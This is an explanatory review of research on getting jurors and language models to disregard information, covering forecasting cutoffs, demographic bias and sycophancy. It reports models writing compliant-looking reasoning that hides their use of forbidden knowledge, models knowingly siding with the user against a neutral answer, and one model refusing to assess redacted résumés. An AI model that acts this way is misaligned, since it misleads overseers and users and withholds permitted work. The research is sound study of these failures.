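A judge can't try to make jurors suspicious of a lawyer's motives, because judges have to appear impartial and doing so would give that lawyer's side grounds for appeal. The defence lawyer can do it in cross-examination or closing argument, and in Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson's newspaper study the lawyer's comments were enough. In their courtroom study, however, the judge joined in, so it's unclear how much the lawyer achieved alone. The lawyer also has to remind jurors of the evidence to complain about it, and the accusation is unfair if a witness simply forgot that he wasn't supposed to mention it.

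A judge can give a substantive reason for disregarding evidence only when that reason is true. The judge can honestly say that a conviction is too old to mean much, or that hearsay is unreliable. But if the police recorded a clear confession without a warrant, the judge would have to mislead the jury to call it weak evidence. The judge could instead explain why the warrant rule matters, as Dietvorst and Simonsohn did with some success. Changing the emphasis may not be enough, though. Thompson and colleagues had the judge stress either the defendant's right to due process or the importance of an accurate verdict, and the choice made no difference.

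Commitment and advice are the easiest to adopt, since they favour neither side and can come before anyone knows what the jurors will have to ignore. Model instructions in New York and California already tell jurors before the trial to disregard any testimony the judge strikes out, and asking them to agree aloud would take a few seconds. There is very little evidence that these additions would help, because neither had a detectable effect of its own in the first study.

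A promise made at the start of a long trial may also need repeating. Hougham describes a 1992 experiment by Schul in which people read eight facts about a fictional person and learned afterwards which ones to ignore. They were better at ignoring them if they had been both warned beforehand and reminded partway through. People who were only warned did slightly worse than people who got no warning.

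Some defence lawyers prefer not to object. At the Michigan trial of John Antonio Poole, who was sentenced to life in prison without parole, the jury heard a statement implicating him that his uncle had made while negotiating a plea bargain. Poole's lawyer didn't object, and an appeals court excused this because an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn attention to it. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the presumption that jurors obey such instructions. The second study by Sandberg and colleagues gives the court's concern little support, since participants convicted at nearly the same rate whether the judge gave the standard instruction or nobody objected. But the evidence in that study had so little influence that a lawyer can't infer much from it about a statement as damaging as the uncle's.

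### Letting jurors talk it over

Sandberg and colleagues left out deliberation, a possible remedy that real juries already have. If a juror starts to rely on a confession the judge excluded, another juror may remind him of the instruction.

In two experiments, London and Nunez (2000), *The effect of jury deliberations on jurors' propensity to disregard inadmissible evidence*, found that inadmissible evidence biased mock jurors less after they deliberated than before. In the first, the judge had excluded incriminating evidence because of due-process concerns, and jurors disregarded it once they had deliberated. This is encouraging because a judge can't honestly call such evidence unreliable just because of how the police obtained it. In the second, jurors misjudged how much the evidence had affected their verdicts, so the benefit of deliberation probably doesn't depend on each juror noticing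 his own bias. According to Hougham, the meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues also found that such evidence had less influence on juries that deliberated, but only four tests support this finding.

Hans and Doob (1976), in *Section 12 of the Canada Evidence Act*, found the opposite. They told half of their participants that the defendant had a previous conviction on a similar charge. Juries that were told about the conviction were more likely to convict than individuals who were told, and both were more likely to convict than those who weren't told.

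The difference may come from what jurors were allowed to discuss. Canadian law lets a jury hear about a defendant's record for some purposes, so a juror who mentions it has not obviously broken a rule, and the others can treat it as one more point against the defendant. If the judge has excluded the evidence completely, anyone who brings it up is clearly breaking the rule, and the other jurors can say so. If this explanation is right, deliberation should help jurors follow an instruction to disregard evidence more than it helps them follow a limiting instruction. None of these experiments compared the two directly, and the studies also used different cases and kinds of evidence.

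Jurors can also use forbidden evidence without mentioning it, as the Chicago juries may have done with the driver's insurance. Since every member of a real jury has usually heard the forbidden evidence, no one can tell the others how the case looks without it.

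## Forecasting models told to forget what happened after a date

Testing language models as forecasters raises the same problem as telling a jury to disregard evidence it has already heard. If researchers ask a model about future events, they may have to wait months or years for the outcomes, and by then the model is out of date. Asking about past events gives a result the same day, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training, in which case the researchers are testing its memory.

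One way to test a model's forecasting is to ask only about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. But new models have recent cutoffs, so few such events have happened yet, and comparing several models requires events after the latest cutoff. Many researchers have therefore tried simulated ignorance, telling a model to answer as if it did not know something it learned in training. A typical instruction is to "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023". If models could follow it, almost any recorded event could become a test question.

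According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the economists Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models often reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, and that telling them to respect a historical cutoff date didn't prevent it. People given a similar task tend to show hindsight bias.

The task also differs from ignoring a document because it is hard to remove a trained model's knowledge of an election and then ask it the same question again, as a user could after deleting a paragraph from its context. Researchers have therefore had to find substitutes for the blinded baseline, and much of the disagreement about their results depends on how good those substitutes are.

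### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

In one study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 45% chance that Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by the start of 2025. They did, so the score for that forecast is (0.45 − 1)², or about 0.30. It gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024. There wasn't one, so the score for that forecast is 0.04², or 0.0016. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

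Because the error is squared, a little knowledge of the outcome can improve the score a lot. If a model would have said 50% without that knowledge, and a vague memory leads it to put 60% on what actually happened, its score improves from 0.25 to 0.16. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the general rule. A forecast that moves halfway towards the true outcome has half the error and a quarter of the squared error, so it gets three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer.

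### Nine models and 477 questions

The two ceasefire forecasts come from *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 had been settled before any model's cutoff, so all nine models might have learned the answers. The other 276 were supposed to have been settled after the latest cutoff, so that no model could have learned them. The models answered with and without an instruction to use no information from after January 1, 2023.

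Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier set of questions than on the later one. If the two sets were equally hard, an instruction that worked perfectly would eliminate this gap. The instruction closed 48% of it, leaving a remaining effect of about 0.5. Mock jurors showed a similar effect in the wiretap experiments, although a share of a gap in Brier scores is not really the same quantity as a share of guilty votes.

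The instruction worked far better on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap and left 0.010, than on geopolitical ones, where it closed only 33% and left 0.111. These figures imply original gaps of about 0.11 and 0.17, so the models had plenty of business knowledge to disregard and apparently disregarded most of it. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of wars and elections is harder to suppress because the training data cover them so heavily. That is plausible, but the later geopolitical questions may also have been unusually hard.

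### Reasoning that looked obedient

Researchers might detect when a model ignores the date limit by reading its visible reasoning, the step-by-step text it writes before answering. Li and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, check this text for contradictions and for references to anything after the permitted date. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o about such references in 94% of a sample of 36 texts.

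They compared three "reasoning-optimized" models, which developers had trained to reason at length before answering, with six others.

| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with no reference to later events | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Gap left by the instruction, direct answers | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Gap left by the instruction, with written reasoning | 0.097 | 0.067 |

The reasoning models wrote slightly more compliant text and had larger gaps. Li and colleagues think training rewards models for both following instructions and being right, which teaches them to write an innocent-looking argument for an answer they already have.

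The table is weak evidence for that. The difference in compliance is only 0.6 percentage points, and two of the six "other" models are gpt-oss models, which OpenAI also released as reasoning models. A larger gap also doesn't necessarily mean that a model follows the instruction less well. A model that remembers more starts with a bigger advantage on past events, so it could remove the same share of that advantage as a weaker model and still have more left.

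The table does show that the absence of forbidden information in a text is poor evidence that the model disregarded it. Over 98% of the texts in both groups mentioned nothing forbidden, yet a gap remained. Mock jurors' statements that a coerced confession hadn't influenced them were falsely reassuring in the same way.

Individual answers can be hard to judge. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified. They did so in March 2023, so any reviewer could catch this breach. In the Russia–Ukraine case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that lasting ceasefires within a year are fairly rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough starting point, and settled on 4%. It may have used what it knew about the war in 2023, but a sensible person might also have said 4% in January of that year. This kind of influence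 shows up only in the average over many questions.

### Whether the later questions were harder

The whole result depends on comparing two different sets of questions, so the later set may simply have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues looked at how human forecasters on Metaculus did in the first two weeks after each question opened. The humans scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, almost no difference. The models' scores in the same comparison were 0.11 and 0.24. (Those seem to be scores without the instruction, since the gaps reported for instructed models average only about 0.07.)

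This is reassuring about the questions, but the humans could read the latest news, while the models were supposed to answer as if it were January 2023. A model that fully followed that instruction would have been forecasting the earlier events at most sixteen months ahead and most of the later ones at least two years ahead. Forecasts of more distant events are usually worse, so some of the gap might have remained even if every model had followed the instruction.

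A second check avoids this problem by giving the same questions to two models with different cutoffs. On questions settled in the last three months of 2024, GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which has a later cutoff, scored 0.136 (lower is better). On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek's earlier lead wasn't simply due to better forecasting. Each model's scores also worsened sharply around its own cutoff, not at a shared date.

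This is the best evidence in the study that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but it compares only one pair of models over three months, and the study reports neither a margin of error nor the number of questions. The evidence also depends on knowing when DeepSeek's training data ended. Li and colleagues give December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs by testing what models know, found no published date for the preceding version, DeepSeek-V3.1, and put its cutoff at July 2024. If the newer version also knew little about events after July 2024, it would have known few of the outcomes, and its better score would need another explanation.

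The question dates are not entirely reliable either. The ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon began in November 2024, before the January 2025 cutoff listed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet the study counts the question about it among those whose answers the model couldn't have known. Such mistakes would make the gap look smaller than it was.

Zhang and Stadie raise a more general objection by proving that scores from past events cannot, without some outside comparison, separate a model's memory of outcomes from its ordinary background knowledge. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least thirty days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier half of the questions, by as much as 0.061 on a Brier scale measured against crowd forecasts, because a model knows more about the situation just after its cutoff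 than about the situation a year later. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about testing models as investors. Markets change too, so a drop in performance after the cutoff doesn't prove that a model had memorized earlier prices.

A gap of 0.061 is nearly as large as the gap of about 0.07 that remained after the instruction in the study by Li and colleagues, so much of what they measured might not be memory of outcomes. This matters a good deal for judging how well a model forecasts, but less for judging whether the instruction worked, because a model told to forget everything after January 2023 shouldn't use background news from 2024 either.

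### Changing only the date

A neater design keeps the question the same and changes the date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) asked three models to forecast American interest rates, inflation and growth a year ahead. One example prompt gives the date as May 15, 2005, the Federal Reserve's interest rate as 3.0%, growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%. It tells the model not to use any other knowledge of the world after May 2002. A second prompt has the same figures and restriction but gives the date as February 15, 2030.

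A model that follows the instruction uses the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be about the same. If it gives different forecasts for 2005, it is probably using information about 2005. For each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, the researchers collected 100 forecasts with each prompt. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed the test.

Kimi-K2's answer to the 2005 prompt illustrates innocent-looking reasoning. The model discussed only how the Federal Reserve had behaved in the 1990s, assumed a quarter-point rise at each of the next eight meetings, and forecast a rate of 5.0% for May 15, 2006. The Federal Reserve had raised its rate to 5% five days before that date, after a quarter-point rise at every meeting. A good economist might have made the same forecast, so one exact answer is weak evidence that the model used later knowledge.

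Failing the test doesn't prove that a model had learned the outcome. It might treat 2030 differently for an unrelated reason, or misinterpret a prompt that says today is 2005 but forbids using knowledge from after 2002. Eliseev and Seleznev partly checked the first possibility by moving the forbidden period to the end of the models' training data and varying the future date. The forecasts mostly changed much less than they did between real and fake dates. Their test is good at detecting that the instruction failed, but it doesn't measure how much the failure improved the forecasts.

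### When the right answer is known

Results look more hopeful when researchers know exactly how a model without the later information should answer. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models that their memory ended on a certain date, then asked three kinds of question. The first kind was about facts that had changed, such as who is president. The second was about the meanings of words, so a model with a cutoff around 2010 should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. The third was about things that a later event had altered indirectly.

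DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o had average success rates of 82.5% on changed facts, 70.0% on word meanings, and only 19.2% on the indirect questions. One indirect question was when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. A model trained only on data through 2018 would answer 2020, the planned year, but most models' training data include the Games' postponement to 2021 because of the pandemic.

This is harder because the question doesn't mention the pandemic, so nothing in it indicates that a forbidden event is relevant. The model has to recognize that "2021" depends on information it was told to disregard, and then work out what people expected beforehand. Jurors face a similar problem when an excluded confession has changed how they see a quarrel or an alibi. A second difficulty looks more like unwillingness. When a question is about a fact that has changed, the answer that follows the instruction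 was true at the time. But the Tokyo Games were never held in 2020, so a model trained to give correct answers has to give a wrong one.

Gao and colleagues found that reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 72.3% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, succeeded 15.2% of the time. This supports the first explanation, since working through the problem gives a model a chance to find the hidden connection.

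In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the instruction by adding two steps. The model first states in one sentence its cutoff and what it may not use. Then, before answering, it summarizes the relevant facts and their years in one sentence. The first step resembles the promise that Sandberg and colleagues asked jurors to make.

One test used 900 wars, battles and other events since the thirteenth century, all of which Llama 3.3 could date correctly. The model was then told that its knowledge ended at a date up to ten years before the event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The success rate was 0.720 with the basic instruction and 0.895 with both additions. The right answer was always "no", so a prompt that merely made the model more likely to say "no" would also have raised the score. Including some events from before the cutoff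 would have shown whether this had happened.

Their results on the indirect questions are better evidence because each question has four possible answers. The table gives the share of questions on which each model picked the answer that fitted the cutoff.

| Model | Basic instruction | With "think step by step" | With both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.390 | 0.326 | 0.586 |
| GPT-4o | 0.505 | 0.251 | 0.664 |
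| gpt-oss-120b | 0.616 | 0.612 | 0.702 |

The additions helped all three models, but about a third of the answers were still wrong. Success rates also differ widely between studies. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o succeeded 57% of the time in this study and 14% in the earlier one, on the looser measure that counts any change of answer. Asai and colleagues dropped questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

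### Two kinds of step-by-step reasoning

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success rate, whereas reasoning models had done far better than others in the study by Gao and colleagues. The findings are compatible because developers had trained those reasoning models extensively to reason, while most of the models asked to think step by step lacked such training. The request made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which had been trained that way.

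Asai and colleagues suspect that when an ordinary model reasons aloud, it brings up facts related to the question, including forbidden ones, and then uses them. A model with more training in reasoning may be better at detecting and correcting this mistake. Nobody has tested this directly, but one of their transcripts shows a model bringing up a forbidden fact. Asked whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, with a cutoff at the end of 2020, the model wrote that the country's legislature had voted for it on June 9, 2021. It then added that it had no information about events after 2020, and answered "No". The answer followed the cutoff even though the reasoning had not, which is the reverse of the usual worry about visible reasoning.

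Reasoning models succeed here but show larger gaps on the Metaculus questions, perhaps partly because the tasks differ. A model can work out that people in 2018 expected the Olympics to be held in 2020. But no similar record shows what probability it would have given to a ceasefire if it had never heard how the war went. It has to invent a number, and its knowledge of the outcome can push that number slightly in the right direction without contradicting anything it writes. If this explanation is right, success on questions like the Olympics one is a poor guide to whether a model can forecast past events without being influenced by their outcomes.

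### Models released in 2026

Newer models still fail to disregard later information, and how often they fail depends heavily on the test. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) told three leading models from early 2026 to use only what was known by a certain date, then asked them about later events. The table shows how often each model gave the true outcome anyway.

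| Cutoff before the event | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 49.6% | 48.0% | 44.0% |
| 14 days | 13.1% | 11.5% | 41.8% |
| 30 days | 7.2% | 5.2% | 40.5% |
| Average | 22.3% | 20.5% | 42.0% |

These figures count every correct answer as a leak, including guesses that didn't rely on memory, and there is no blinded baseline to show how many correct guesses to expect. Many outcomes are fairly predictable the day before, which could explain part of the steep decline for GPT-5.4 and Claude. Gemini's rate hardly changed between one day and thirty days before the outcome, which looks more like memory, since guesses should be less accurate further ahead.

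Telling a model to "use only information available before" a date worked better than telling it to "assume today is" that date, and both instructions worked better before the question than after it. This fits the earlier suggestion that an instruction should come first. Ding and colleagues also found that training smaller models to recognize forbidden answers reduced leaks far more than rewording the prompt did.

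Another measure gives much lower numbers. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each model's written explanation into separate claims, checked when each became public, and weighted the claims by their effect on the forecast. When the models were only told to respect the date, claims that became public after it made up 5.2% of the weighted total for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. On questions later than the models' cutoffs, the figures were between 0.2% and 0.6%, so the method rarely flags claims wrongly. But it covers only the written explanation, and a model's knowledge of an outcome can improve its forecast without appearing there.

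Zhang and Stadie looked for an effect on the forecasts themselves. If a model remembers outcomes, its scores should worsen abruptly at its cutoff, while the benefit of ordinary background knowledge should fade gradually. They compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with those that related models had made before the events happened, and found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. The estimate uses only 60 questions from before that date. A different comparison found no significant jump for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.6 or DeepSeek-V3.1, but it could easily have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. Their tests measure leaks in general and don't isolate the effect of an instruction to forget.

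Keeping later information out of the context is also difficult. Researchers often let a model search the web but only show it pages dated before a cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 past questions. For 41% of them, at least one page revealed the answer, often because someone had updated an old page or its listed date was wrong. A model scored 0.10 when it read such pages and 0.24 when it read pages that didn't reveal the answer (lower is better).

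Some researchers have gone back to collecting forecasts and waiting for the results. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects models' estimates of American economic statistics before the government publishes the figures. The wait for a monthly inflation report is only weeks, but this method can't show this year how well a model predicts wars or elections several years ahead.

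## Models told to ignore race, gender or the user's side

Researchers can delete an applicant's race from a prompt far more easily than they can remove a model's knowledge of an election. They can then give the edited prompt to a fresh copy of the model and see what it decides without being told the applicant's race. This provides a baseline for each decision, whereas jury experiments provide one only for the average of a group.

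Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the small Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B in this way. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, in which "yes" always favoured the person. They wrote eight versions of each decision, one for every combination of two genders and four races, which made 520 versions. A ninth version of each mentioned neither race nor gender and called the person "they".

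They measured each answer as a logit difference. Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it might write next. The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes", which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". At 0, the two answers are equally likely. At +1 the chance of "yes" is 73%, at +2 it is 88%, and at −2 it is 12%. If a model gives an applicant +3 when it knows her race and gender and +1 when it doesn't, its answer is 2 logits away from its blinded answer.

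The table shows the average distance from the blinded answer, whichever direction the answer moved.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Question about what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
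| Redacted version added, original still in the context | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. Dividing each row by the first gives a rough counterpart of the remaining effect. With the instruction to ignore, the ratio is 1.9 for Qwen and 1.2 for GPT-4.1. With the instruction to imagine not knowing, it is 4.1 and 2.4. These figures can't be negative, though, so they don't distinguish a model that overcorrected from one that became more biased.

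### Smaller gaps between groups, larger errors in single decisions

The same instructions helped by the more usual measure, which is whether a model treats one group better than another on average. Those gaps mostly shrank, but both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the blinded answer for an applicant is −2, a 12% chance of "yes". When the prompt mentions race, the model gives −2 if the applicant is white and −1 if he is Black. After an instruction to ignore race, it gives +2 in both cases. The gap between the groups is gone, but both applicants get a probable "yes" where the blinded model would probably have said "no". In the experiment, the question about not knowing similarly made "yes" much more likely, particularly where the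 blinded answer was "no".

Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. For one scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits with no instruction. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits. If it then favoured men by the same amount in a loan decision, the average would show no bias even though both decisions were biased.

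Some of the gap between the instructed and blinded answers probably comes from the wording of the instructions and not from race or gender. The blinded answers came from the plain question, without the added sentence about discrimination, and that sentence might make a model more generous to everybody. Adding it to the version without race and gender would show how large this effect is. Either way, the applicant gets a different answer from the blinded one, but a general shift towards "yes" is a different fault from failing to ignore race.

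The last row of the table shows whether a redacted copy helps while the original is still in the context. The researchers asked each model to rewrite the situation without race or gender, supplied a correct rewrite as though the model had produced it, and told the model to imagine it had never seen the original. Race and gender then had no detectable systematic effect on either model's answers. But the answers were still far from the blinded ones, with Qwen leaning towards "no" and GPT-4.1 towards "yes". Here too, the conversation about removing race may itself have influenced the answers.

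Christian and Mazor report distances in logits. A large distance shows that a model isn't reproducing its blinded answer, but not how many decisions, such as loan approvals, changed. If the blinded answer is +6 logits, the chance of "yes" is 99.8%, and a shift of 3.85 towards "no" still leaves it at 90%. The same shift would reverse a close decision.

### Sixty disputes

The second half of the study concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whatever the merits. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes between people such as neighbours, colleagues and relatives. In one, flatmates disagree about whether to wash up straight after dinner or leave the dishes to soak overnight. Every prompt gave both sides' accounts and asked which side the model would support. The researchers changed only which account was called "my side" and which came first.

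When a position was the user's own, Qwen's support for it rose by an average of 16.1 logits and GPT-4.1's by 9.3. In an evenly balanced dispute, a shift of 9.3 could raise the chance of the model siding with a person from 1% to 99% if that person is the user. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average but leaned against them in a minority of disputes.

A model that didn't know which side was the user's would show no shift, so the remaining effect is easy to calculate. For Qwen, the remaining effect was at least about 0.7 under every instruction. For GPT-4.1, the effect was between 0.3 and 0.7 when it was told to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. But when the user wrote "Do not be sycophantic or biased in my favor", GPT-4.1 became biased against the user by 5.9 logits, a remaining effect of −0.6.

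Newer models respond to such instructions just as unpredictably. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models debatable questions and added a remark such as "It is certainly the case" or its opposite. Telling the models not to be sycophantic partly reduced the remark's influence on Claude Sonnet 4.6, increased its influence on Llama 4 Scout, and made Claude Haiku 4.5 lean further against the user.

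A longer prompt with ten worked examples of a five-step procedure worked better. In the procedure, the model writes down what the user's remark suggests, what it would answer if the remark had suggested the opposite, what general knowledge supports, what it would say if it ignored the remark, and its answer. Before the examples were added, Claude Opus 4.6 was about 25 times as likely to say "yes" after a confident "yes" remark as after a confident "no" remark. With them, which remark it saw made almost no difference. Gemma 3 still followed the user to some extent, and Haiku leaned even further against the user.

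This seems to contradict the finding that imagining ignorance made answers worse. One explanation is that the models in the other study had to answer in one word, while these wrote out several intermediate answers first. The tests also measure different things. Bhalla and Gligorić checked whether a model answered the same way after both remarks, but a model could do that and still answer differently than it would have with no remark at all.

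*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods for making models resist unsupported pressure from users often also made them less willing to change their answers when the user offered real evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić checked for this problem in Claude Sonnet and found that it still responded to evidence after the five-step procedure.

### Asking a copy that never knew

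Christian and Mazor propose letting the model consult a blinded copy of itself. The model reads the full question, writes a version without the forbidden information, and sends it to a fresh copy, which sees nothing else. The original model reads the copy's answer before giving its own. This is a little like a mistrial followed by a new jury, except that the old jury writes the case summary and can overrule the new verdict.

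The researchers told the models that this tool existed but not when to use it. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time. When asked what they would have decided without knowing them, the rates were 8% for Qwen and 35% for GPT-4.1. When told not to discriminate, the models almost never used it.

The models' redactions were also incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it left a gendered pronoun in 33% of its messages when told to ignore that information and in 18% when asked about not knowing it. Qwen did so in 78% and 65% of its messages, and it sometimes stated the race or gender as well. Some messages left out the question, as though the copy had access to the earlier conversation.

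Christian and Mazor therefore tested the last step separately by supplying a correct redaction and the copy's answer. Since the copy might say either "yes" or "no", they combined the two cases:

P(final yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes after copy's yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes after copy's no)

Suppose the copy says "yes" 70% of the time. If the original model always repeats the copy's answer, it also says "yes" 70% of the time. If it repeats the answer 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, it says "yes" 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

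Both models mostly repeated the blinded copy's answer. Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than their answers without any instruction, and showed no significant bias for or against any group. Much of this success follows from the design, because a model that always repeats the copy's answer can't be biased by information the copy never saw. The experiment mainly shows that models will accept the copy's answer. Someone who only wants a blinded decision could use that answer directly.

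### When models overruled the copy

In the disputes, Qwen almost never called the tool, and GPT-4.1 called it roughly 20–70% of the time, depending on the instruction. When models did call it, they often told the copy too little. The researchers again supplied the blinded answers themselves, this time replacing "my side" and "their side" with random letters. The table shows how often each model followed its copy.

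| The blinded copy sided with | Qwen2.5-7B followed it | GPT-4.1 followed it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 94% | 83% |
| The other party | 89% | 76% |

(The paper also gives 85% as Qwen's overall rate, which can't be right if both of its figures in the table are, since the overall rate should fall between them.)

A model that overruled its copy only on the merits would have no obvious reason to do so more often when the copy sided against the user, so the difference in rates is evidence of bias. Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they favoured the user despite having the neutral answer in their context and an instruction not to favour the user. But the difference in rates doesn't show that they did so knowingly. Whatever inclines a model towards the user in an ordinary answer could also make it less likely to repeat an answer that goes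 against the user. As with jurors, failing to follow the instruction doesn't by itself show whether the model was unable or unwilling to follow it. The differences are also small, and they weren't statistically significant for Qwen under the instruction to ignore or for GPT-4.1 under the instruction not to be sycophantic.

The procedure is still useful for supervision. Anyone checking the model can read the question it sent, the copy's answer and the final decision, and so see each case where the model overruled the copy. The procedure requires an extra call to the model and takes longer to give an answer.

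A model may also check its own work better in a fresh session, since the earlier conversation could bias it towards approving what it wrote. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by putting 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts and having Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The score combined the share of errors the model found with the share of its reports that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh review. The paper's first version claimed a clear advantage over the single review too, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that he couldn't verify the records of one run.

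### An earlier success for instructions

The idea that a sentence in the prompt can prevent discrimination owes much to *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, varying the person's age, race and gender. With no instruction, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60.

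In one of their best instructions, Tamkin and colleagues told the model that the full profile was included because of a "technical quirk" and that using protected characteristics was illegal, then asked it to imagine a redacted version. This reduced the average discrimination score to about 0.15 logits, a difference that would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into about 54%. The model's decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with those it made without the instruction, which the researchers took as a sign that the instruction had not distorted them much.

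This check couldn't have detected the problem in the later study. It compared the new answers with the model's original answers, which already reflected the person's race and gender, rather than with blinded ones. Correlation also stays the same when every answer shifts by the same amount. If the instruction had added 3 logits to every answer, the correlation would have been 1, even though many decisions would have changed from "no" to "yes".

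The test questions were also flawed. A language model had written the separate versions, and Christian and Mazor found that 91% of the sets meant to differ only by race also differed in some other way. For example, a 60-year-old military recruit was called "elderly" in the version about a white woman and "young" in the one about a Hispanic woman. Christian and Mazor rebuilt the questions from fixed templates for their own experiment.

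### Hiring decisions

Later studies of hiring found that instructions can work in a simple test and fail in a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four anti-bias instructions on several models. The models showed almost no bias when the prompt gave only a basic description of the task. When it also described the employer, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. Mistral Small's racial gap, for example, rose from 2 points to 11.

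The models' explanations did not reveal their bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed. The model's visible reasoning mentioned neither.

In a study of Japanese hiring, removing names from résumés reduced gender bias much more than telling models to ignore them. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. Those with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. An instruction to disregard the name and gender left an effect of about 0.9, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all the difference, as it had to, since nothing else differed. However, GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to assess 42% of the redacted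 résumés.

Deleting the name from a real résumé may not be enough, because other clues remain. When Karvonen and Marks left out names but added membership of a college's alumni group, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. Deleting the college would remove that clue, but an employer may have a legitimate reason to want to know the college. Karvonen and Marks got better results by finding the patterns in the models' internal activity that distinguished race and gender and setting them to a neutral midpoint, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points.

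Telling a model to compensate for a known bias is risky because the direction of the bias varies by task. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five mostly older models estimated salaries 1–3% higher for male versions of a résumé, even when the prompt described the model as a senior expert with fairness training. The male and female versions also contained different stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which accounted for part of the gap.

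The newest models may have less bias to correct. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which could be chance. Being listed first mattered at least as much as any demographic difference.

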